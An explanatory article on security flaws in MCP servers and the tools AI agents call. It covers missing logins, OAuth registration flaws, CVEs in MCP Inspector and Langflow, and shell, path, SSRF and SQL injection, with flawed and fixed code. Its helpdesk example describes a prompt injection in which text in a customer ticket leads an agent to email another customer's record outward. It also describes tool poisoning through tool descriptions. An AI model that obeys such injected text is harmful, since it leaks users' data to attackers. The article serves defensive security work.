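# Security flaws in the third-party tools that AI agents call

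## How an AI agent calls a third-party tool and what each step trusts

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools. A tool is a function outside the model, such as one that reads a file, queries a database or sends an email. The model alone can only produce text, so the agent needs tools to act on anything else, and often somebody other than the agent's maker wrote them. That outside code runs with real permissions, and its output goes back to the model, which chooses the next action partly based on it. Flaws in such tools therefore include both ordinary programming errors, such as a missing password check, and plain sentences that make an agent that reads them misbehave, which are less familiar to software engineers.

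In March 2023, OpenAI launched plugins that let ChatGPT call services from companies such as Expedia and Slack, and it expected open standards to follow (*ChatGPT plugins*, 2023). Anthropic released one, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) now describes it as the de facto standard. In July 2026, the MCP project counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026), though such counts include downloads by automated builds as well as by people.

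### The parts, and a helpdesk

The Model Context Protocol (2026) overview describes three roles. The host is the application that runs the model and interacts with the user, such as Claude Desktop or Visual Studio Code. The server is the program that offers tools. The client is the part of the host that connects to a server, and the host creates a separate client for each server.

Take an invented case. A small online shop answers its customers' emails with the help of an agent, and it has connected the agent to a helpdesk server that an outside developer wrote. The server offers four tools:

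- `read_ticket` returns a customer's message together with that customer's record.
- `fetch_page(url)` downloads a web page and returns its text.
- `export_report(filename)` writes a summary of recent tickets to a file.
- `send_reply(address, text)` sends an email from the shop's own address.

To do this work, the server holds two secrets, the password to the shop's customer database and a key for its email service. The model sees neither and doesn't need to, because the server uses the email key on its behalf whenever the model calls `send_reply`.

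### One call from start to finish

A support worker asks the agent to answer ticket 4182. Before the model can act on the request, the host has to connect to the server, either by starting it as a process on the same machine or by contacting it over the network. In both cases the host trusts its own configuration, and will run whatever command or contact whatever address the configuration contains.

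Under the Model Context Protocol's November 2025 specification, a client calling a remote server first performed a handshake, and the server could then issue a session ID for the client to repeat in every later message. The project compared the old and new forms in May 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026), and the final revision of 28 July dropped both the handshake and the session. Each request now carries its own protocol version and a list of what the client supports. Servers on older versions still expect the handshake. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that the 7,973 servers in its study were live by sending them one.

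Next the client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server answers with its tool definitions. A tool definition gives the tool's name, a description in plain language and a list of parameters, the named slots that a caller has to fill. The one for `read_ticket` might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "read_ticket",
  "description": "Return a customer's message and record. Use before replying.",
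  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "ticket_id": { "type": "string", "description": "Ticket number" }
    },
    "required": ["ticket_id"]
  }
}
```

Nothing in the exchange confirms that the description matches what the code does. *Tools* (2026), the part of the Model Context Protocol specification that governs this step, requires clients to distrust a tool's "annotations" (optional labels about its behaviour) unless they come from a trusted server. It includes no such warning about the description, although the same publisher writes both and the description is the one the model depends on.

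The host then combines the definitions from all its servers into one list and puts that list in the model's context, the text the model reads before it produces anything. Tool names need to be unique only within a single server, so two servers may each offer a tool called `search`, and the host needs its own way to tell them apart. According to the NSA, attackers have exploited such name clashes to make some systems load the attackers' code instead of the intended tool.

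The model now reads the support worker's request and the list of tools, picks `read_ticket`, and writes the argument, which is the value that goes into the parameter. The client sends the result of that choice to the server as a `tools/call` request. (The example leaves out the version information that every request must now carry.)

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
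  "params": {
    "name": "read_ticket",
    "arguments": { "ticket_id": "4182" }
  }
}
```

A person may or may not see the call before it goes out. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends, but does not require, that a human be able to refuse a call (it uses "should" rather than "must").

On the server, the call runs the handler, the code that does the tool's work. Here the handler logs in to the database with the shop's password and looks up the ticket. The specification requires servers to validate all inputs. The parameter list lets a server check that `ticket_id` is a string, but not that the ticket concerns the case in hand. For `export_report`, the type "string" would allow a path to a different file as well as the name of a report. Someone can also run a server that ignores the validation requirement. The NSA points out that, according to the protocol's own documentation,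 MCP cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol level.

The handler returns the ticket, and the host adds it to the conversation for the model to read. The model's context now contains text written by a customer whom nobody at the shop has met. The specification recommends that clients check results before passing them on. The NSA goes further and advises treating every output as untrusted input to the next step, even from a component that has passed review. The cycle then repeats as the model reads the ticket, perhaps fetches a page the customer mentioned, writes an answer and calls `send_reply`.

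The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) states that a server should receive only the information it needs and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host keeps the full history and enforces these boundaries. This separation limits what a server can learn much more than what it can influence, because the same model receives the definitions and results from every server, and text from one server can affect a call to another.

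### Whose permissions a server has

A tool definition sets out what the model may ask for, but what the server's process can do depends mainly on where that process runs.

A local server runs on the user's machine. The usual kind exchanges messages with the host through the operating system's standard input and output, so remote networks can't reach it. But it runs under the user's identity and inherits access to the user's files and environment settings, as *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) explains. If the shop installs the helpdesk server on a support worker's laptop without further precautions, the server's code can open that worker's private documents and stored keys, even though none of its four tools needs them.

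A remote server runs on its operator's machine, with whatever permissions the operator has given it there. It cannot open files on the support worker's laptop, but it can use the secrets it holds and any access to online accounts that users have granted it. It also has a network address at which other people can try to reach it. According to Zhou and colleagues, a local server stays inside the host's trust boundary, while a remote server has all the obligations of an ordinary web application. Developers do not always notice these obligations. The hosting platforms that Padilla lists, including Vercel and Railway, provide public addresses without adding a login of their own. MCP had no authentication requirement at first, and rules on authentication were added only in later revisions.

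Most users get their servers from somebody else, and one place to find them is a registry, which is a public directory of servers. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected the entire public MCP registry in August 2026 and counted 21,643 servers with 72,606 published versions. About 73% of the version records listed a software package to install and about 36% listed a remote address, with some listing both. Anyone may publish there. The user's software looks up a server's name at installation, and the code published under that name then runs with access to the user's credentials and files. Kraishan found that the MCP ecosystem largely lacks the safeguards that older software directories built up over a decade, such as signatures and automatic malware screening.

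The terms "skill" and "plugin" are sometimes confused. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task needs it. A plugin, in current usage, is a package that adds abilities to an application in one step, and it may contain skills, connections to servers, or both. Zhou and colleagues cite guidance from Anthropic that skills and command-line programs can often handle local work, while MCP connects agents to remote services. For security, the contents of a package matter more than its label. A skill from a stranger puts the stranger's text in the model's context, and any script it includes puts the stranger's code on the user's machine.

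### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection occurs when a model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction from its user. This can happen because the user's request, the tool definitions and the tool results all reach the model as text in one context, and nothing reliably separates instructions from other text. Padilla traces several classes of MCP flaw to this lack of separation, since the agent treats tool descriptions and retrieved content as trusted context and then writes the arguments that set code running. The problem predates MCP. Before the plugin launch in 2023, OpenAI's testers found ways for plugins without safeguards to carry out prompt injection and send fraudulent emails.

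Suppose ticket 4182 ends with a paragraph meant for the agent, not the shop's staff, asking it to open another customer's ticket and email the contents to an outside address. If the model complies, it calls `read_ticket` a second time and then `send_reply`. Both calls are well formed and come from the shop's own agent over its normal connection. The handlers contain no bug in the usual sense, and the server works as its developer intended, but it is carrying out a request from whoever wrote that paragraph rather than from the shop.

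Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning that someone without its authority tricks it into using that authority for them. Here the server has the database password and the email key, and the customer, who has neither, has found a way to direct it. Christian Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* attributes the problem to missing information, since MCP does not inherently pass the user's identity from the host to the server, and a server with high privileges may end up giving everybody the same access. That explanation is right for servers without authentication. A server that requires a personal access token can identify which user's agent is calling, but it cannot determine whether the call began with the user's wishes or with a paragraph in a ticket, which is the information it would need in the helpdesk case.

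The term also has narrower uses in the MCP literature. In the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* it refers to a flaw in OAuth, the standard by which a user lets one service act on an account at another without handing over a password. The flaw can arise when an MCP server stands between many clients and some outside service, and identifies itself to that service by one fixed ID. It runs as follows:

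1. A user approves the connection once, and the outside service leaves a cookie in the user's browser to record the consent.
2. An attacker registers a client of their own with the MCP server and sends the user a link.
3. The user clicks. The outside service finds the cookie and skips its consent screen.
4. The MCP server sends an authorization code to the attacker, who exchanges it for access in the user's name.

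The MCP server can prevent this by getting the user's consent separately for each client before sending the user to the outside service. Kraishan uses the term differently, for a server that forwards a caller's credential to another service, whose records then attribute the server's actions to the credential's original holder. In all of these cases, a program uses authority on behalf of someone who should not have it.

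### Four sources of danger

Attackers differ in what they can reach, and a defence that stops one may be useless against another. Studies also differ in which threats they consider, so their percentages measure different things. Padilla assumes an outsider who can only send requests to a server. Zhou and colleagues also consider outsiders who lure users to malicious pages, but assume the server itself is uncompromised. Kraishan searches source code for signs of several threats, including hostile tool descriptions.

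**A stranger on the network** can attack a server without going through the model. They send `tools/list` to an open server, receive a list of its tools, and start calling them. They can get in because the server lacks authentication or accepts connections from the whole network by default. They can then attack handlers that fail to check their arguments. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of servers that required no login, and most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. One was a company's customer-management server, meant for internal use, where anyone able to connect could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

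**Someone who writes text that the model reads** can attack without connecting to the server. For the helpdesk, this could be any customer or the owner of any page that `fetch_page` downloads. The attacker's instructions reach the model in tool results. Requiring a login doesn't prevent this, because the agent logs in properly and then acts on what it has read. The attacker can do more damage if the agent has excessive permissions, or has tools that are harmless alone but dangerous in sequence, such as `read_ticket` and `send_reply`. The attacker can also get the model to write a harmful argument for a tool call, and so exploit a flaw in a handler on a server that strangers can't contact.

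**A hostile or hijacked publisher** controls the server's code and its tool definitions. A publisher is hijacked when an honest developer loses control of an account and someone else releases the next version. The publisher can hide instructions to the model in a tool definition (tool poisoning) or change a server after users have approved it. The second is often easy because, according to the NSA, a server that a user already trusts can frequently gain new capabilities or access to new data without fresh approval. With local servers, the publisher may not need to manipulate the model at all. The Model Context Protocol security guide warns of harmful commands in the settings that launch a server and harmful code in the package itself. Either can run before the agent makes its first tool call, so checks on tool calls would miss it.

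**An honest developer who made a mistake** leaves openings for the others to attack. Typical mistakes are a missing login, an argument that goes unchecked into a database query or a file path, launch settings that let outsiders choose which command runs, and permissions far wider than the task requires. Some of these are harmless at first. The NSA gives the example of a simple weather server that is deployed without restrictions, which is reasonable enough for public forecasts, and later adapted to handle sensitive information about the people or property at each location.

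## Missing authentication and servers open to the network by default

Authentication checks who is calling a server, and authorization determines what that caller may do. A server with neither lets any caller use everything the server can access. If the shop ran its helpdesk server at a public address without a login, a stranger who found the address could call `read_ticket` with one ticket number after another and read the customers' messages.

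Developers rarely expose a server without authentication on purpose. One company left out the login by mistake, and Zhou and colleagues could query its customer records. In most cases, a default setting contributes to the exposure.

### How a server comes to answer anyone

A program that listens for network connections on the address 127.0.0.1, also called localhost, receives them only from the same machine. Listening on 0.0.0.0 opens it to every network the machine belongs to, which for a laptop can mean the office network or a café's wireless. Developers often have reason to choose 0.0.0.0, because a program inside a container (an isolated environment for running software) usually cannot receive outside requests without it. The setting then tends to stay when the same program runs directly on a laptop or on a cloud machine with a public address.

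A stranger can also send requests to a server through a user's browser. A web page can send requests to another address, but the browser normally stops the page from reading the replies. A server's cross-origin settings can lift that restriction for trusted websites. A developer may lift it for all websites to avoid error messages during testing, and after that any page a user opens can read the server's replies.

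Some software also ships with its login turned off so that it works the first time someone starts it. Padilla traces this habit in MCP to the protocol's origins in local servers, which the operating system already shields from the network. The software development kits kept this convenience for internet-facing servers and do not enable authentication by default. Padilla compares this with Elasticsearch and Redis, two widely used data stores whose early versions accepted network connections without a password, so users had to secure their installations afterwards.

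### MCP Inspector and the web page in the next tab

MCP Inspector is a tool from the MCP project for testing and debugging servers. It consists of a page in the developer's browser and a proxy, a program on the same machine that starts the server under test and passes messages to it. Starting a local server means running a command, so the proxy runs commands on request.

OSV's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, records that versions before 0.14.1 had no authentication between the two parts. (A CVE number is the public identifier of a known flaw.) Anything that could send the proxy a request could therefore make it run a command. That may seem acceptable for a program on the developer's own machine, but the developer's browser is on that machine too, and it runs scripts from every site the developer visits. Recorded Future's *Anthropic MCP Inspector*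 describes the usual attack:

1. A developer who has Inspector running opens a malicious web page.
2. A script in the page sends a request to 0.0.0.0, which many systems treat as "this machine" when it is the destination.
3. The proxy receives what looks like a local request, cannot distinguish it from one sent by Inspector's own page, and runs the command in it.

The browser's rule against reading replies does not help here, because the command runs before there is a reply to read.

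The security company Oligo showed that attackers can also get in through DNS rebinding. Browsers let a page's script read replies from the page's own domain, and the domain's owner controls which IP address it points to. An attacker first points a domain at their own web server, which delivers the page, and then points it at 127.0.0.1, the developer's own machine. The script's requests now go to that machine, and the script can read the replies because the domain name has not changed.

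Oligo's report, *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* (Lumelsky, 2025), rates the flaw's severity at 9.4 out of 10 and lists what an attacker could do next, including stealing data and moving to other machines on the network. According to the security company SOCRadar, a researcher first reported the problem on 26 March 2025, Oligo reported it on 18 April, and the fix came on 13 June. Version 0.14.1 requires a session credential that other websites do not have. It also checks two headers that the browser attaches to requests. Origin names the site a request came from, and Host names the site in the requested URL. After DNS rebinding, Host still contains the attacker's domain, so the proxy can refuse the request.

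Any local server that listens on a network address needs the same checks. Servers that use standard input and output don't listen on one, so this attack cannot reach them.

### Langflow's automatic login

Langflow is an open-source program for building agents and workflows, and it can offer those workflows to other agents as MCP tools. A setting called auto-login signs visitors in as administrators without a password. According to a comment in the code, the setting should be used only in development environments, but The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) found it on by default in version 1.12.8, released on 22 October 2026.

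IBM handles Langflow's vulnerability reports, and its bulletins from the second half of 2026 describe the problems one such default can cause. According to IBM's *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint* (2026), published in July, anyone who could reach the login address could get a superuser token valid for 365 days. Langflow's default cross-origin settings also accepted requests from any website, so a malicious page could collect a token through a user's browser, much as in the Inspector attack.

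An administrator's token lets an attacker do more in Langflow than in most programs. Tenable's *Langflow Unauthenticated Access*, a note for users of its security scanner, points out that Langflow is designed to run its users' Python code and does so without a sandbox. Anyone with access can therefore run code on the machine. IBM (2026) described this combination of access and code execution as CVE-2026-9198 in a separate July bulletin and rated its severity 9.8. In August, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added it to its catalog of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

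Version 1.10.1 fixed both July flaws. IBM's August bulletin, *Langflow is affected by multiple authentication bypass, path traversal, authorization*, includes a similar mistake in how Langflow handles MCP. Each Langflow project has a setting for how MCP callers must identify themselves, and its default value is "none". The code that decided who needed a key left that value off its list, so when an add-on called MCP Composer was active, Langflow treated anonymous callers as the superuser. IBM attributed this to an incomplete earlier fix. IBM's *Unauthenticated Cross-User MCP Resource Access and Tool Execution* describes a flaw that let anonymous callers run tools even in projects that other users had protected with OAuth, because one of the MCP connection points did not enforce project ownership.

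On 28 October IBM published another bulletin, *Langflow OSS is affected by multiple vulnerabilities* (listed in Cornelißen, 2026, *Langflow*). It covers four flaws in Langflow itself. Attackers can exploit two of them, both rated 9.8, without an account. The Hacker News quotes IBM describing one of the four as "an incomplete remediation of an auto-login security control". Another lets a caller without an account run code through MCP tool enumeration (the `tools/list` step). The flaws affect every release from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8.

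Metasploit, a public collection of attack software, contains a module for one of the two critical flaws. The module connects to a Langflow server's MCP address without credentials and lists the tools, but runs no code. Its author tested it with auto-login turned on, and IBM's bulletin leaves unclear whether servers with auto-login turned off are vulnerable. Turning auto-login off is therefore no substitute for upgrading to version 1.13.0, the only release with the fixes. Langflow's developers also turned auto-login off by default in that release. Neither critical flaw was in CISA's catalog on 30 October.

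### How many servers ask for no login

To find remote MCP servers, Zhou and colleagues queried FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index machines on the internet, and got 28,715 candidate addresses. They used a handshake to confirm that 7,973 of them were live. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools to anyone, 2,312 (29%) required a static key (a fixed secret sent with each request), and 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth. Two researchers checked a random hundred of the 7,973 and found only one that was not an MCP server.

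The count of servers is reliable, but it does not measure how much sensitive data is exposed. Zhou and colleagues do not say how many of the open servers they inspected, so the one exposed customer database cannot be used to estimate how common such cases are. The search engines also miss servers behind firewalls and on private networks. The count would also have left out any server that rejected unauthenticated requests with anything other than a well-formed MCP message, which probably raises the open share somewhat.

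Padilla reports a far more alarming figure, that 91.8% of audited servers (380 of 414) lacked OAuth. But a server without OAuth may still require a static key or a password, and Padilla's own notes to the data make that distinction, although the discussion goes on to call 91.8% the rate of "unauthenticated servers". In the one measurement run that recorded whether tools needed any credential at all, 106 of 464 servers needed none, or about 23%. The two studies look quite different when the same things stand side by side:

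| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| Servers without OAuth | 69.55% of 7,973 | 91.8% of 414 |
| Servers that required no credential | 40.55% of 7,973 | about 23% of 464 |

Padilla's servers were less likely to use OAuth and less likely to have no authentication at all. Part of the difference must come from how each study found its servers, since Padilla drew on eleven sources, including code repositories and MCP directories. Static keys do not always add much protection. In the advisories Padilla filed, the keys were often predictable or empty, which is no safer than having no key.

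The audit also left out many of the servers most likely to have a strict login. Padilla's discovery program confirmed a server only if it completed the handshake, and set aside those that returned an authentication error. The audit then excluded 226 of the 640 confirmed servers because they rejected the test requests, replied in the wrong format or had gone offline. Padilla acknowledges that the excluded servers may differ in security and that the size of any difference can't be determined from the study. The 91.8% figure therefore covers only servers that accepted a stranger's test requests, and should not be applied to remote MCP servers in general.

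Padilla's count of 687 tools that can run shell commands without authentication also needs careful reading. A shell command can do nearly anything the server's account can, so even a few such tools on open servers would be serious. Padilla identified the tools by their names and descriptions, such as `run_command`, and by the parameters they advertised. A match does not establish that the handler passes its argument to a real shell, or that the shell can access anything outside a sandbox. The figure also counts tools rather than servers, and one server may offer a dozen. Only one of the four runs recorded whether servers required a credential, so the claim that all 687 tools needed none is less well supported than the exact number makes it seem.

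Any such count also goes out of date quickly. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July 2026, 193 were gone three days later. Only 9 of the 41 that Padilla had rated critical were gone, so the most dangerous servers may tend to last longer, though 41 is a small sample.

### An OAuth login, step by step

OAuth suits a remote server with many users, because each of them can log in and give consent without anyone handing out keys by hand. Suppose the helpdesk server's developer offers it as a remote service, and a support worker's agent connects for the first time. Zhou and colleagues describe the stages of such a login, which runs as follows:

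1. The client sends the server a request without a credential. The server refuses it and points the client to an authorization server, the program that handles logins and issues tokens.
2. The client registers with the authorization server. It supplies a redirect address, where the browser should go after the login, and receives a client ID.
3. The client makes up a long random string, called the verifier, and computes a hash of it, called the challenge.
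4. The client opens the worker's browser at the authorization server. The link contains the client ID, the redirect address, the challenge and a random value named `state`.
5. The worker logs in and sees a consent page, which should show which program is asking and where the result will go.
6. Once the worker agrees, the authorization server sends the browser to the redirect address with a short-lived authorization code and the same `state` value. The client checks that the value matches its own.
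7. The client sends the code and the verifier to the authorization server, which hashes the verifier and compares the result with the challenge from step 4. If they match, it issues an access token and cancels the code.
8. The client attaches the token to its later requests to the helpdesk server.

The verifier and challenge make up PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). In the recommended form, the challenge is the SHA-256 hash of the verifier:

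$$\text{challenge} = \text{SHA-256}(\text{verifier})$$

Nobody can practically compute the verifier from the challenge, so a thief who sees the link in step 4 and steals the code in step 6 still cannot complete step 7. In an older variant called "plain", the challenge is the verifier itself, so anyone who sees the link also sees the verifier. MCP depends heavily on PKCE because its clients run on users' own machines, and anyone could extract a password built into such a client.

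When a website lets users log in through a large provider, its developer has usually registered with that provider in advance. MCP has too many combinations of clients and servers for that, so many authorization servers accept dynamic client registration, which lets an unknown program register itself with a single request and no human review. Zhou and colleagues found dynamic registration on 1,118 of the 2,428 servers that used OAuth.

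Many servers then add a second login. For instance, a server that works with a user's Notion documents needs its own token from Notion, so it sends the user through a similar process at Notion and has to keep the two logins matched.

### Where the login broke

Zhou and colleagues could test 119 servers from start to finish, and all of them had at least one flaw. They started with the 1,118 servers that had dynamic registration, since a test program cannot register by hand, then removed duplicates, servers that did not work, and 316 behind strict company access controls. The results therefore cover servers that let unknown clients register and outsiders log in, so servers run with more care are probably underrepresented.

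The researchers used a program that reconstructed each login from network traffic and tried altered requests. They checked its 379 alerts by hand and found that 325 were real. Their counts for the individual flaws add up to 335, and the paper does not explain the difference.

| Stage | Flaw | Servers (of 119) | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Accepts any redirect address from an anonymous client | 114 | Allow only approved kinds of address |
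| Registration | Accepts a client ID that nobody registered | 12 | Look the ID up before showing a consent page |
| PKCE | Lets a request omit the challenge or use "plain" | 81 | Refuse requests without a hashed challenge |
| Consent | Does not show the redirect address | 72 | Show the exact address and warn about localhost |
| Redirect | Accepts an address that differs from the registered one | 28 | Require an exact match |
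| Redirect | `state` is missing or predictable | 3 | Use a fresh random value each time |
| Token exchange | Accepts the same code twice | 6 | Cancel the code after its first use |
| Second login | Omits PKCE at the outside service | 12 | Use PKCE in both logins |
| Second login | Lets outsiders alter the return address stored in `state` | 7 | Keep the return address on the server |

The two registration flaws together affected 115 servers, or 96.6%. In the more common one, the attacker registers a client whose redirect address is a machine they control, then sends a victim the resulting login link. The victim sees the service's real login page and approves access. The authorization server then sends the authorization code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token and can call the server's tools as the victim. PKCE does not prevent this, because the attacker started the login and so has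 the right verifier. Seven of the study's nine CVEs were for this flaw, including one in a server that gives coding agents access to a company's error-monitoring data.

The main remaining safeguard is the consent page, where an attentive user might notice a strange address, but on 72 of the servers the page did not show the address.

The second login creates a weakness that each party may miss. One server in the study managed database projects and used an outside login service. It put the address to which it would later forward the user in the `state` value, and trusted whatever value came back. An attacker could edit that address and send the altered link to a victim. The outside service would work correctly and return a valid code to the MCP server, which would forward it to the attacker. To avoid harming real users, Zhou and colleagues only confirmed that such weaknesses existed on live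 servers, and tested complete account takeovers in controlled environments.

How much of the 96.6% is due to developer error is debatable. Dynamic registration exists to admit unknown clients, and the MCP specification did not forbid servers to accept arbitrary redirect addresses. Zhou and colleagues recommend changing the restriction on redirect addresses from a "should" to a "must", which implies that many of the 114 servers were doing something unwise but permitted. The attack works either way, but if the cause is mainly the specification and ready-made login software, correcting servers one at a time will be slow, and changing the specification or the common software would reach many more of them.

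### What the protocol has required since 2024

After the first specification of November 2024, which had no authentication requirement, the next three revisions added rules quickly, as Zhou and colleagues recount:

- March 2025: OAuth 2.1 became the framework for logins over the network. Clients had to use PKCE, and the specification recommended dynamic registration.
- June 2025: Servers had to publish which authorization server they use and reject tokens issued for a different server.
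- November 2025: A new way for clients to identify themselves, the Client ID Metadata Document, became the preferred one. Dynamic registration remained mainly for compatibility with older software.

A client's developer can publish a metadata document at a web address, and that address serves as the client ID. The document lists the permitted redirect addresses, so an outsider cannot add another. An attacker can still publish their own document, but only under a domain they control, which the consent page can show to the user.

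Zhou and colleagues call OAuth 2.1 mandatory from March 2025, while Padilla, writing in July 2026, says the specification treats OAuth as optional. The two statements are compatible because the specification defines how a network login should work but lets operators decide whether to have one. An operator can therefore run a server with no login and still follow the protocol.

Several login protections were also only recommendations when Zhou and colleagues wrote in May 2026, including the consent page's warning about localhost addresses and the use of metadata documents instead of dynamic registration. The PKCE rule applied to clients, and Zhou and colleagues want the specification to require authorization servers to enforce it too. An attacker who writes their own login link can ignore a rule for clients, so the protection works only if the authorization server refuses links that break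 it.

The July 2026 revision dropped the session. A server that used to check a caller's credential once and then rely on the session ID now has to check a credential on every request to identify the caller. Padilla would go further and change the default so that network servers require OAuth unless the developer explicitly turns it off. Padilla would also have the public directories show whether each server requires a login before anyone connects to it.

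## Injection through the parameters of a tool call

A login establishes whose agent is calling a server, but not where the arguments in the call came from. The model writes each argument from whatever is in its context, which may include a customer's email or a page from a stranger's website. If the handler puts the argument into a shell command, file path, web address or database query, whoever wrote the email or page may be able to control what the command does or which file the server opens. Security engineers call this attack injection and the operation that does the harm a sink.

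### Why an argument from the model is untrusted

A customer's ticket might ask the shop to save its ticket summary under a certain file name. The model may treat this as part of its task and call `export_report` with the customer's text as the argument. The customer has then chosen one of the server's inputs without ever connecting to the server or having an account on it.

CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-53107*, an entry in a Croatian list of known flaws, describes the same route into a server for Git, which tracks versions of source code. Someone asks an agent to read a project's change log, and text hidden in the log leads the agent to make further calls. The handler receives only a string, so it cannot distinguish a support worker's wording from an attacker's.

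A parameter list that requires only a string lets all of this through. A developer can make the list stricter, for instance by allowing only digits in `ticket_id`. A stricter list isn't enough for a file name or a web address, because the danger depends on what it resolves to when the handler uses it. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a project-messaging server whose tool took a web address as a string and extracted a project number from it. The developer expected digits but never checked for them, and the handler put whatever it extracted into a file path.

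Tool definitions rarely include warnings for the model either. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found security guidance in 7% of the tool descriptions and under 2% of the parameter descriptions for 1,856 tools from 100 MCP servers. The check therefore belongs in the handler, just before the sink, and its form depends on what the sink does.

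### Shell commands

A shell is the program that interprets typed commands, and it gives some characters a special meaning. A semicolon, for example, ends one command and starts another. If a handler builds a command by joining its own text to an argument, an argument containing such characters can add a second command, which runs with the server's permissions. *CVE-2025-53107 Detail*, from the US National Vulnerability Database, records this mistake in @cyanheads/git-mcp-server, which put unchecked parameters into a shell command until version 2.1.5.

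The repair is to start the program directly and pass it a list of arguments:

```python
# Flawed: a shell interprets the whole line, including the argument
subprocess.run("git log " + branch, shell=True)

# Repaired: no shell, and the argument cannot pass for an option
if branch.startswith("-"):
    raise ValueError("Not a branch name")
subprocess.run(["git", "log", branch])
```

In the repaired version, Git receives the branch name as a single item, whatever characters it contains. Sun and colleagues consider this the strongest of the common fixes because it removes the point where injection could happen. A list of permitted values protects only if it is complete.

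The check on the first character addresses a problem that the list does not. Many programs read a value that begins with a dash as an option, and some options write files or start other programs. Exploiting this behavior is called argument injection, and it can occur without a shell.

A tool may run a shell command that a reviewer would have no reason to suspect from its description. For example, the file-writing tool in Bytebot, an open-source agent with about 11,000 stars on GitHub, put the destination path into a shell command that ran with administrator rights. A malicious path could therefore give an attacker full control inside the program's container.

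(Some tools exist to run commands, and for those the argument is the command. A list of arguments cannot make them safe, so their protection has to come from permissions and isolation. The settings that launch a local server contain a command too, which runs before any tool call.)

### File paths, with `export_report` repaired

The helpdesk's `export_report` should write only to the reports folder. The flawed handler joins the folder's name to the argument and opens the resulting path. Two dots in a path mean "the folder above", so an argument that contains them can lead out of the reports folder and into any other folder that the server's process can write to. The attacker could then overwrite a settings file or a script. Engineers call this flaw path traversal, and in a tool that reads files, it exposes their contents.

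```python
# Flawed: the argument can lead out of the folder
def export_report(filename):
    with open("/srv/helpdesk/reports/" + filename, "w") as f:
        f.write(summarise_tickets())

# Repaired: work out the real location, then check the folder
REPORTS = Path("/srv/helpdesk/reports").resolve()

def export_report(filename):
    path = (REPORTS / filename).resolve()
    if not path.is_relative_to(REPORTS):
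        raise ValueError("Reports must stay in the reports folder")
    with open(path, "x") as f:
        f.write(summarise_tickets())
```

The handler has to call `resolve()` before it checks the path. `resolve()` works out the double dots and follows symbolic links, which are entries in one folder that point to a file or folder elsewhere, so an earlier check could examine a different path from the one the handler opens. The check also has to compare folders, not just text, because `reports-old` begins with the same letters as `reports`. Opening a file in mode `"x"` fails if the file already exists, so a bad request cannot overwrite an earlier report.

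The shop could avoid most of this by dropping the parameter and letting the handler name each report by date, since nobody needs the model to choose a file name.

### Web addresses, with `fetch_page` repaired

`fetch_page` downloads whatever address the model supplies, and the request comes from inside the server's network. An attacker can therefore use it to reach pages that are closed to the outside, such as an internal administration page. Engineers call this flaw server-side request forgery, or SSRF. On a rented cloud machine, a more valuable target is the provider's metadata service at 169.254.169.254, where the machine can collect its own settings and, often, temporary credentials. A handler that fetches this address returns the credentials to the model as if they were a web page.

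```python
# Flawed: fetches anything the server can reach
def fetch_page(url):
    return requests.get(url).text

# Repaired: look the name up once, check the result, connect to that result
def fetch_page(url):
    parts = urlsplit(url)
    if parts.scheme not in ("http", "https"):
        raise ValueError("Not a web address")
    ip = resolve_once(parts.hostname)
    if not ipaddress.ip_address(ip).is_global:
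        raise ValueError("Not a public address")
    return download(url, connect_to=ip, follow_redirects=False)
```

(`resolve_once` and `download` stand for helper functions that the developer has to supply. The first returns one numeric address for a host name, and the second connects to exactly that address.)

Checking the text of the URL is not enough, because anyone who owns a domain can point it at an internal machine. Checking the IP address also fails if the download then looks the name up again. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists domains that resolve to one address during the check and another during use. This is DNS rebinding, which also worked against MCP Inspector, but here the target is a server. The repaired handler therefore looks the name up only once. It also refuses redirects, since a public page could otherwise forward the request to an internal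 one.

The Markdownify server converts web pages to plain text. Its page-fetching tool originally checked only that the address wasn't empty (CVE-2025-5276). A patch then limited the tool to web addresses and rejected private IP addresses. According to Shi and colleagues, a user soon pointed out that the new check could be bypassed in all the ways already known for the library it came from. The patched code also tested the host name as written, so a domain name that pointed to an internal machine would apparently have passed.

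Oliveira and Fiser also recommend firewall rules against SSRF in *Hunt Them All*, a study for the security company Trend Micro. If the helpdesk server doesn't need to connect to internal machines, the firewall can block such connections even when the handler's check misses them.

### Database queries

`read_ticket` looks up a ticket in the customer database. If its handler inserts the argument directly into the text of a query, a quotation mark in the argument can end the value early, and the database then treats the rest of the argument as part of the query. An attacker could use this to read all customer records or, if the handler's database account permits it, delete them.

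```python
# Flawed: the argument becomes part of the query
db.execute("SELECT * FROM tickets WHERE id = '" + ticket_id + "'")

# Repaired: the database receives the argument separately
db.execute("SELECT * FROM tickets WHERE id = ?", (ticket_id,))
```

The question mark is a bound parameter. The database fixes the query's structure first, then treats the argument only as a value, so no character in the argument can change what the query does. Bound parameters cannot stand for table or column names, so if a tool lets the model choose a column to sort by, the handler should look the choice up in a fixed list.

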